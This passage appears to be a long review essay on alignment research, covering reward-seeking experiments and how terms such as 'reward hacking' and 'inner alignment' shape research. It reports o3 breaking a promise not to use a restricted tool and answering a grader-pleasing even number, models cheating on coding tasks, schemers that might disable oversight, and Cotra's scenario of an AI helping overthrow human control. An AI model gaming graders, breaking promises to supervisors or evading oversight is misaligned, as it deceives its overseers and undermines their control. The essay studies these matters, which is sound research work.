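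In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

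The rate of 87 percent was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a lot, which would make sense if the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent.

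Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy showed the largest gap for the party it was trained to flatter. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one coding style, the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after that training, while the gap for a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

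The flattery test is the better check, because using cheating models to validate a measure of reward-seeking assumes that cheating and reward-seeking go together, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Højmark and colleagues say that neither implies the other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeker can behave well when it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

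The o3 results are strong evidence against a simple version of the habit explanation, because a fixed habit would not change with the model's beliefs about its grader. A more general habit of doing whatever graders seem to want would change, but that is close to seeking a good grade. The results don't distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that seeks to pass the task as graded. In the promise test, finishing the task and getting reward go together, so the model never faces the choice between them that Turner's test requires.

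Some of the transcripts come closer to that choice. In one, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 answered 4, giving up the user's task for a better grade. However, the researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, and the model did not try to alter the reward signal.

The dispute also depends on how reward-seeking is defined. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the method, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whatever its further reason for doing so. By this measure, the tested versions of o3 sought reward to a considerable degree. Turner's term requires a model to reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task, so his prediction could still be right.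 But the results are evidence against the expectation that training leaves models indifferent to their graders.

The method has its own weakness, since *Shallow Beliefs* found that beliefs from training documents don't always affect a model as expected. They clearly affected behaviour in the o3 tests, so this weakness is mainly a reason not to read too much into a small gap. The paper also reports that, on targeted evaluations, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please them in 39 to 42 percent. Some of those actions must have come without such reasoning, and someone who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

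### Cheating when a task goes badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions that lead up to cheating. They used everyday stories with no examples of cheating to find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to things going badly, which they call "task badness". In three open models, activity along this direction rose as failures accumulated, and on very hard or impossible coding tasks it rose over the turns before the model cheated.

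In one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, subtracting a moderate amount of this activity reduced cheating more than subtracting similar directions for desperation or for the impossibility of the task. Subtracting much more made the model read failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activity distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so there it may track failure more than an inclination to cheat.

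The experiment on Qwen changed the model's internal activity directly, so it is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It suggests that cheating is partly a response to failure. Failure could trigger a habit of cheating, or the model could want to pass and have run out of honest ways to do so. A reward-seeker might also cheat only after honest attempts failed if it considered cheating risky. The name "task badness" describes the stories that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used to find the direction, but it doesn't establish that the model feels pressure.

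### Reward-seeking as one outcome among several

The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, is a framework for predicting which patterns of thought would cause their own survival in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by the same author, describes three kinds of AI that could do equally well in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over what the deployed model does, as an end in itself. Schemers want that influence as a means to some long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as copying the answers to tests and flattering users. The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right would count as part of a kludge.

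Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all cheat in training whenever cheating was rewarded, so a record of cheating doesn't show which of the three a model is. They differ after training. Given more power, a fitness-seeker might look for new ways to secure its score, and a schemer might disable oversight. A kludge is less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything that worked before. For this reason, Redwood Research considers rote tricks less dangerous than fitness-seeking.

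This account agrees with Turner that selecting for reward doesn't by itself produce a model that wants reward. But it gives reward-seeking more weight than Turner does, because a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage. One reader doubted that such a goal saves much learning, because a model that has learned "I should do well on evaluations" must still learn how to do well on each of them, and this may be most of what it has to learn.

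Redwood Research also argues that reward in the ordinary sense is only one thing a fitness-seeker might want. In basic policy gradient methods, the quantity that strengthens an action at time t is often its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5. An action that brings a reward of 1 immediately has a return of 1, and one that brings a reward of 1.5 a step later has a return of 0.75. A model that seeks the return on each action would choose the first, while one that seeks the total reward over the episode would choose the second. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, as is common for language models, every action in an episode has the same return and the two models behave alike. Another possible fitness-seeker would give up reward now if that made developers more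 likely to deploy it.

These categories also rest on assumptions. They describe motives that lead to nearly the best possible behaviour in training, though real training may stop well short of that. The later post also acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of a system's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. Redwood Research treats its types as idealized and expects real cases to blur the lines between them. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

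### When training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking would win. It divides training attempts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use. The toy model resembles a standard equation from the study of evolution, in which the share p of reward-seeking attempts changes at the rate

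dp/dt = p(1 − p)(S_reward − S_local)

S_reward and S_local are the success rates of the two approaches. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds of reward-seeking grow by 0.2 per unit of time. Starting from a share of 1 percent, reward-seeking would take about 23 units to reach half of all attempts. But if the specific skills became equally successful after 10 units, the share would stop growing at about 7 percent. A model can therefore reach a perfect score while reward-seeking is still rare.

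Training on many kinds of task changes this if learning to seek reward on one task carries over to others. In the example, if this carryover made reward-seeking spread four times as fast while the specific skills still took 10 units to catch up, reward-seeking's share would reach about 97 percent. In the toy model, more varied training can make up for a lower initial chance of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with tasks of differing similarity gave similar results, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as specific skills.

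The result depends mostly on those conditions, and no one has yet measured them in a real training run. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task through specific skills doesn't help a model's reward-seeking attempts at the same task, which its author considers unrealistic. Readers added that it ignores how hard each skill is to learn, and that an ability like arithmetic carries over to many tasks without involving any thought about reward. The author presents the formulas mainly as a source of hypotheses and proposes testing the ideas on small language models in which researchers can set the relevant quantities.

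*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that the strategies a model happens to try first can grow at the expense of others, so two models trained on the same rewards may end up with different ways of thinking. This agrees with Turner's emphasis on what an agent tries early on. His critics could also use this point in the case of language models, because text about reward-seeking AIs may already have influenced those first attempts.

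*Physics of RL* reports that researchers have already observed reward-seeking reasoning that arose naturally in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, from the same month, says its author knows of no observed reward-seekers. Both can be right because they use the term differently. The first uses "reward-seeker" for a model that habitually reasons about getting reward, for any purpose, and acts on that reasoning, while the second means a model that cares about reward for its own sake.

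### Offering a model its own reward

A more direct test would give a model the choice in Turner's definition. Redwood Research suggests "honest tests", in which developers give a model real control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects developers to refuse to deploy it afterward. A model that wants to pass tests, or that has only a set of habits, would have no particular reason to change its reward. A schemer might leave the reward alone to look safe.

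The test works only if the model believes the offer. A model that wants the reward might still do nothing because it suspects that its developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Developers could try to earn a reputation for honesty with their models, but Redwood Research doubts that this would be enough. If developers train a model against the test, it might stop seeking reward, or it might just learn that such offers are never real.

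## How terms steer research before the theory is tested

Words can affect which experiments people run long before any experiment has shown whether the words fit. For example, the test in which developers offer a model control of its own reward only makes sense to someone who separates seeking reward from doing a task well. A researcher who calls both "reward hacking" has less reason to think of that test. The documented cases in alignment research work in different ways, and some are much better evidence than others.

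### Dividing the work

People who divide a problem tend to divide the work the same way. Researchers who accept the split between inner and outer alignment can work on loss functions and leave others to ask what networks learn from them. Turner objected to this in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, because a team could spend years making a loss function safe to maximize even though a safe system may not need such a function. It is unclear how many teams were doing so. In January 2023 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Turner's research group at the time, called the strategy "prevalent" in a notice about the essay but gave no count.

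One proposal for getting large numbers of people to work on alignment would split the problem into building an AI that can optimize any mathematical function and expressing human values as such a function. Its author wanted problems that resembled ordinary mathematics, so that many people could work on them in parallel, and thought this worthwhile even if each problem became harder.

Splitting alignment into outer and inner problems can speed up research even if it adds to the total work. Suppose the undivided problem takes 100 person-years, but only five people can usefully work on it at once, so it takes 20 years. If each half takes 150 person-years but 50 people can work on it at once, both halves can be finished in three years. The split doesn't help if the two solutions don't fit together, since a perfect loss function is of little use when nobody can train a network to pursue it. It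 can also lead researchers to overlook tools that help with both halves. One researcher who considers the split an excellent starting point has warned that methods for reading a network's internal workings are such tools, because they connect designers' intentions directly with the network's goals.

### Approaches the vocabulary leaves out

Under the 2019 definitions, a model that is safe because it never adopted its training objective counts as an inner alignment failure. A designer who wants such a model therefore has to describe the plan as a failure. Hubinger recognized this gap in 2021.

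A similar gap came up on AXRP, when Filan described a process that could pull a half-trained AI towards whatever people want. He thought this would make designers less likely to forget part of what they want, since the people who want it would still be there. Pope doubted that such a process exists. In his view, goals are more or less exclusively products of learning systems, and GPT-4's goal is not to minimize predictive loss, although its developers trained it with that loss. If he is right, a plan to "align the AI to goal X" leaves out the question of which goals training can produce. But his own plan, to copy the process that forms human values, gives designers little help if they want an AI with a motive that people don't normally have, such as complete willingness to let others switch it off.

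The best-documented case is the term "utility function". An agent with a utility function u chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

EU(action) = Σ p(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

The standard theorem that justifies this formula assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A robot that collects coins and cleans rooms might have no exchange rate between the two, and so no preference between option A (3 coins and 3 rooms) and option B (5 coins and 1 room). If B gains a coin, the robot prefers the improved B to the old one but still has no preference between the improved B and A. No utility function can describe this robot, because if A and B had equal utility, the improved B would have to beat A.

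The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa thinks people overuse expected utility mainly because they have no good mathematics for goal-directed systems that don't maximize it. On this account, a researcher may know that a robot like the one above is possible and still write papers about utility maximizers, because the existing theorems are about those agents. Scott Garrabrant, who rejects expected utility theory for reasons unrelated to training, says people "assumed [it] all over the place, without tracking the dependency". Others in the same discussion replied that the case for AI risk needs only systems that are good at achieving their goals. If they are right, the vocabulary has limited the mathematics researchers develop more than it has distorted their conclusions.

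### What a result counts as evidence for

Researchers decide what a result shows partly by the category they put it in. In the clearest case, Turner almost retracted a correct prediction because he had used "reward hacking" for two kinds of cheating.

"Human difficulty" may be another such category. To study whether people can supervise AI on questions too hard for people to check, researchers can train a model on answers to easy questions and test it on hard ones. A commenter who works on these experiments reported that different measures of human difficulty correlate at only about 0.05 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, one measure accounts for just 9 percent of the variation in another, so a question that is hard by one measure is often easy by another. The same trained model could pass or fail the test depending on how the experimenters sorted the questions, and a pass would be weak evidence about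 questions that are hard in some other sense. The commenter added that the correlations might be low because current datasets don't contain large enough differences in difficulty for any measure to detect.

### Conclusions from everyday meanings

In his 2024 essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner criticizes terms whose ordinary meanings lead people to conclusions that nobody has argued for. In mathematics, an expectation is an average weighted by probability, so an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expectation of 5. In ordinary speech, an expectation is something a person believes will happen. Turner thinks this ordinary meaning helps make it seem plausible that agents maximize expected reward, because it suggests an agent with beliefs about its reward. He concludes that much of the argument that AI poses a risk of accidents rests on "subtle word games", and he advises readers to trust neither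 the community's concepts nor him.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that many of the terms are suggestive, and said most of the relevant people would too. But he thought the terms do little harm to someone who has done enough technical work with them to think about the actual training process. He also pointed out that showing the words are misleading doesn't show that the case for AI risk depends on them. Turner replied that a substantial part of the case does depend on them, and that some of the people Greenblatt had in mind had invented the terms and still used them.

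Turner and Greenblatt disagreed about a 2022 scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which an AI called Alex learns from rewards and eventually helps overthrow human control. Turner thought she relied heavily on the word "reward" to predict what Alex would pursue after training. Greenblatt thought she had been reasonably careful, since she admits that "maximize reward" is ambiguous and considers several readings.

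Lawrence Chan put "optimizer", "mesa optimization" and "utility" among the worst terms on Turner's list and added some of his own, including "goal", "subagent" and "shard", the last of which is a term from Turner's own theory. Chan had met many people who confidently predicted disaster on the basis of word games, but he said they were mostly newcomers, and that senior researchers and people who worked with real models were much less confused. He blamed recruitment, in which very junior people explain the arguments to even more junior people, reducing detailed arguments to a few memorable phrases.

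If Chan is right, confusion should fall with experience, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers who gave inconsistent answers to Shah's quiz worked on alignment full time, and Turner says he misunderstood reward while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning. But Shah's group changed their minds quickly once they talked, as you would expect if they understood more than their first reactions showed. Chan relied on conversations he remembered and gave no numbers for either group.

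Several commenters thought Turner's criticism was misdirected. One was confident that when he said "the purpose of RL is to maximise reward", he meant something Turner would accept, but he felt he was "walking on eggshells" because someone might judge him confused. He wanted critics to wait until a word had led to a bad inference. Another thought that collecting examples of muddled reasoning discredits people who reason well, and that a field depends more on its best work than on its average work. The second argument is a fair reply to the claim that the field has failed, but many newcomers choose their research topics with the average explanation in mind.

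Turner was suspicious of people who worry about "goal-directed optimizers" and then try to find out what these are. Wei Dai objected that the concept came from academic work such as decision theory, which clearly describes parts of the world but still has open problems, so it is reasonable to be both worried and confused. Turner answered that a researcher could also keep the concept in mind but work on something else, since it may be the wrong way to think about trained networks. A researcher who followed Dai's advice would work on different projects from one who followed Turner's, so their disagreement about the concept steers research.

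### Pope's argument about hidden assumptions

Pope gives a more general reason to suspect a field's vocabulary. He argues that a few unnoticed assumptions can block progress on a problem, and compares this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations when plausible estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates multiply several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, so one badly wrong factor can create the puzzle even if the others are accurate.

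If a framework needs ten independent assumptions and each is 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A critic can therefore be fairly confident that something in the framework is wrong without knowing what. But by the same calculation, Chan's nine theses of shard theory have only a 39 percent chance of all being true. This reasoning counts against every theory with many parts, and it doesn't show that the false assumption is the one slowing progress.

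The argument that faulty assumptions explain slow progress in alignment needs more support, because progress can also be slow when the assumptions are sound. Mathematicians spent about two thousand years trying to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, and they failed because they wrongly assumed that it could be done. Fermat's Last Theorem also went unproved for more than 350 years, but it was true, and mathematicians lacked the methods to prove it. A long series of failures looks much the same in both cases. Alignment is also a young field that few people worked on for most of its history, so we would expect slow progress even if all its assumptions were sound.

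One assumption Pope distrusts is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal. He said on AXRP that people arrived at it by introspection and by "thinking in frames that very much did not predict deep learning". Filan asked whether introspection shouldn't be a good method if brains learn the way networks do. Pope answered that introspection shows a person what their learning has produced at one moment, while the thesis is about what different kinds of training would produce. He added that GPT-4 describes its own workings badly, though its wrong answers still provide some evidence about them.

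This is a good reason to test the thesis but a weak reason to reject it, because many machine learning experts also failed to predict deep learning. Pope warned that deep learning, like quantum mechanics, is very hard to understand by analogy. Shard theory reasons from people to networks, so the warning seems to apply to it. Pope avoids this by classing human learning and deep learning as cases of the same thing, but that is the kind of assumption he argues we should look for.

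### Evidence for lock-in

Most of the evidence that alignment research is locked in to its concepts is testimony. One commenter on Turner's 2024 essay believed that early alignment research made so little progress largely because people didn't see how much the word "optimization" leaves out. Another, whose username is "mesaoptimizer", no longer endorses that term and says he has confused loose concepts with real training processes dozens of times. Turner makes the most specific claim. His impression is that people will agree that a concept is inappropriate, such as an agent that searches every possible plan, but won't go back over the conclusions they drew from it. One could check this by listing those conclusions and asking people who still hold them what other reasons they have.

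Teaching is firmer evidence that the split persists. In 2022 the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, whose curriculum Ngo designed, spent one week on rewards that don't capture what designers want and another on goals that generalize badly. A student who starts this way may well take the division as basic. But any course has to divide its subject somehow, and this one could teach the two topics without the 2019 claim about internal search. Criticism has also influenced teaching. The main writer of a YouTube channel had planned to explain inner and outer alignment in depth, but decided to cover alternatives as well after reading Turner's essay and material on training stories.

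Hubinger still uses the framework despite his 2021 concession. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he wrote that he and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that inner alignment would probably be easy for models trained purely to predict. He thinks they were right, because such models have remained predictors instead of becoming agents, even as developers made them much larger. He was applying one of the terms to the training of language models, although in 2021 he had given these models as an example of what the terms did not cover.

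The details suggest that this is not lock-in, although it resembles it. The prediction can be put in plainer words without losing its meaning: a network trained only to predict text will not turn into an agent with goals of its own. Hubinger also lowered his probability for this threat in response to the evidence, from between 5 and 10 percent to between 1 and 5 percent. Someone locked in to a framework would keep drawing the same conclusions whatever happened. "Inner alignment" here is more like "oxygen", a familiar label still in use after part of the theory behind it was dropped.

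The framework may still affect what people leave out. In a comment, one reader of the essay added two problems to those that the inner and outer framework describes: people disagree about what an AI should be aligned to, and their values change. An AI aligned in the 1600s, for example, might now enforce values that hardly anyone holds. The 2019 definitions make both problems easy to overlook because they take the intended goal as given, although this reader noticed them anyway.

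*The Field of AI Alignment* gives a different explanation of what steers research. It imagines a researcher, Carol, who is working on how to learn what an AI knows. She realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check it, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She can't see where to start, so she flinches and goes back to something easier. If this is common, new vocabulary would change little, because researchers would still choose problems on which they could make visible progress.

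A better test would compare people who use different vocabularies to study the same object, and there is one small case of this. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze-solving network, then moved the cheese and recorded where the network went, a natural thing to try if you are asking what goal it learned. In 2023 Turner and several colleagues studied the same network. They looked inside it for parts that tracked the cheese and changed them to steer its path, as you might if you expected several separable influences. The different words may have led to the different experiments. But the groups also had different skills and tools, and both chose a small network in a simple maze, as *The Field of AI Alignment* would predict.

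### The case for settling on terms early

Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a field make little cumulative progress until they share a framework. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes early writers on optics who each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations because they could take no common beliefs for granted. Once scientists agree on the foundations, they can study details that would otherwise seem pointless. Kuhn thought they also become better at noticing anomalies, because they know what results to expect.

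One guide for newcomers calls AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't even agree on what the problem is. If that is right, the field can hardly be locked into one framework, though particular groups within it might be. Kuhn's argument would then favour more commitment, including to terms that later turn out to be partly wrong.

Imre Lakatos explained in the 1970s how such commitment can be reasonable. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up and other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that another planet existed, and in 1846 they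 found Neptune. They tried the same adjustment for Mercury, proposing a planet called Vulcan that turned out not to exist, although at the outset the idea looked just as sensible.

Judged this way, the split between inner and outer alignment has a mixed record. The 2019 paper warned that a model trained with the right reward could still competently pursue the wrong objective. The CoinRun experiments could have counted against this if the agent had gone after the relocated coin, but it did not. The prediction about models trained to predict text has also held up so far. But the 2019 definition centered on a model that searches by an internal standard, and the CoinRun experiments did not show that the agent did this. Later redefinitions mostly dropped this requirement instead of leading to new predictions about it, so they look like a retreat from the original theory, although they were useful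 for planning.

Lakatos gives no deadline for abandoning a research programme, and Paul Feyerabend objected that without one the standard rules nothing out. Supporters of the split between inner and outer alignment can always say that it needs more time, and so can supporters of shard theory, though Turner did set himself a rough deadline.

### Testing a definition

Researchers can examine a definition before anyone knows how the research based on it will turn out, for example by using McDermott's renaming test. The test is easy to apply to a bare version of the argument about Alex. With "reward" again renamed G7, the argument is that a coup would eventually bring Alex the most G7, so Alex will attempt one. The argument obviously lacks a step, because it gives no reason why Alex would pursue G7.

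Greenblatt made a substitution of this kind himself when he said that one could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" during training and Cotra's argument would stand. It does if AI systems learn to pursue such things, which is a hypothesis about how networks generalize. Changing the term exposes this missing premise but doesn't show whether it is true. The results with o3, which acted increasingly on its beliefs about graders, give some support to a weak version of the hypothesis.

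The test also catches only the words the tester already suspects. Someone who replaces "reward" may leave "pursue" in place, though it carries just as many assumptions. The new name can imply a theory too. Turner's "cognition-updater" suggests that reward changes a network's thinking, but the formula includes only the probability of actions. Long replacements are also tiring to think with, as several commenters complained. Wentworth prefers to keep a typical example in mind and check each step of an argument against it. If someone says that optimizers want to take over the world, he would ask for an example, such as an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and then ask whether trained systems want things that way. Chan warned that people may mistake an accidental feature of the example for part of the general point.

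Shah proposed a different test in January 2023, for definitions of "objective". Under it, an argument that an AI will be dangerous because of its objective needs a definition that is both probable and predictive. A definition is probable if there is good reason to think that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It is predictive if knowing that a system has such an objective, together with how it behaved in training, lets us infer something important about what it will do in new situations. By this test, the 2019 paper's behavioural objective is probable but not predictive, while its mesa-objective is predictive but may not be probable.

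The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate what happens when an argument shifts from one meaning to the other. The support in the last column is the product of the two probabilities before it.

| Meaning of "objective" | Probability that the system has one | Probability of dangerous behaviour if it does | Support for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its behaviour appears to optimize | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
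| The standard of an internal search | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The first meaning, then the second | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Either definition, used consistently, gives the conclusion a support of about 0.1. The 0.9 comes entirely from changing the definition halfway through. The renaming test would not reliably detect this, because someone who replaced "objective" with G8 throughout could still change the definition of G8 halfway through.

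Shah's test also has gaps. It sets no standard for how well an objective has to predict behaviour, and it doesn't require a comparison with simpler explanations. "It wants to reach the wall" predicts what the CoinRun agent does on most levels, but so does "it goes right". The test also can't show whether a problem divides well into inner and outer parts, because both parts could use a good definition of "objective" even if the division is poor. And it requires a probability that may be impossible to estimate when a concept is new. In 2019 nobody could have said how likely trained networks were to search internally. A strict rule against improbable or uncertain definitions would have excluded the mesa-objective before anyone had looked for one, though an argument that simply assumed one existed should still have been rejected.
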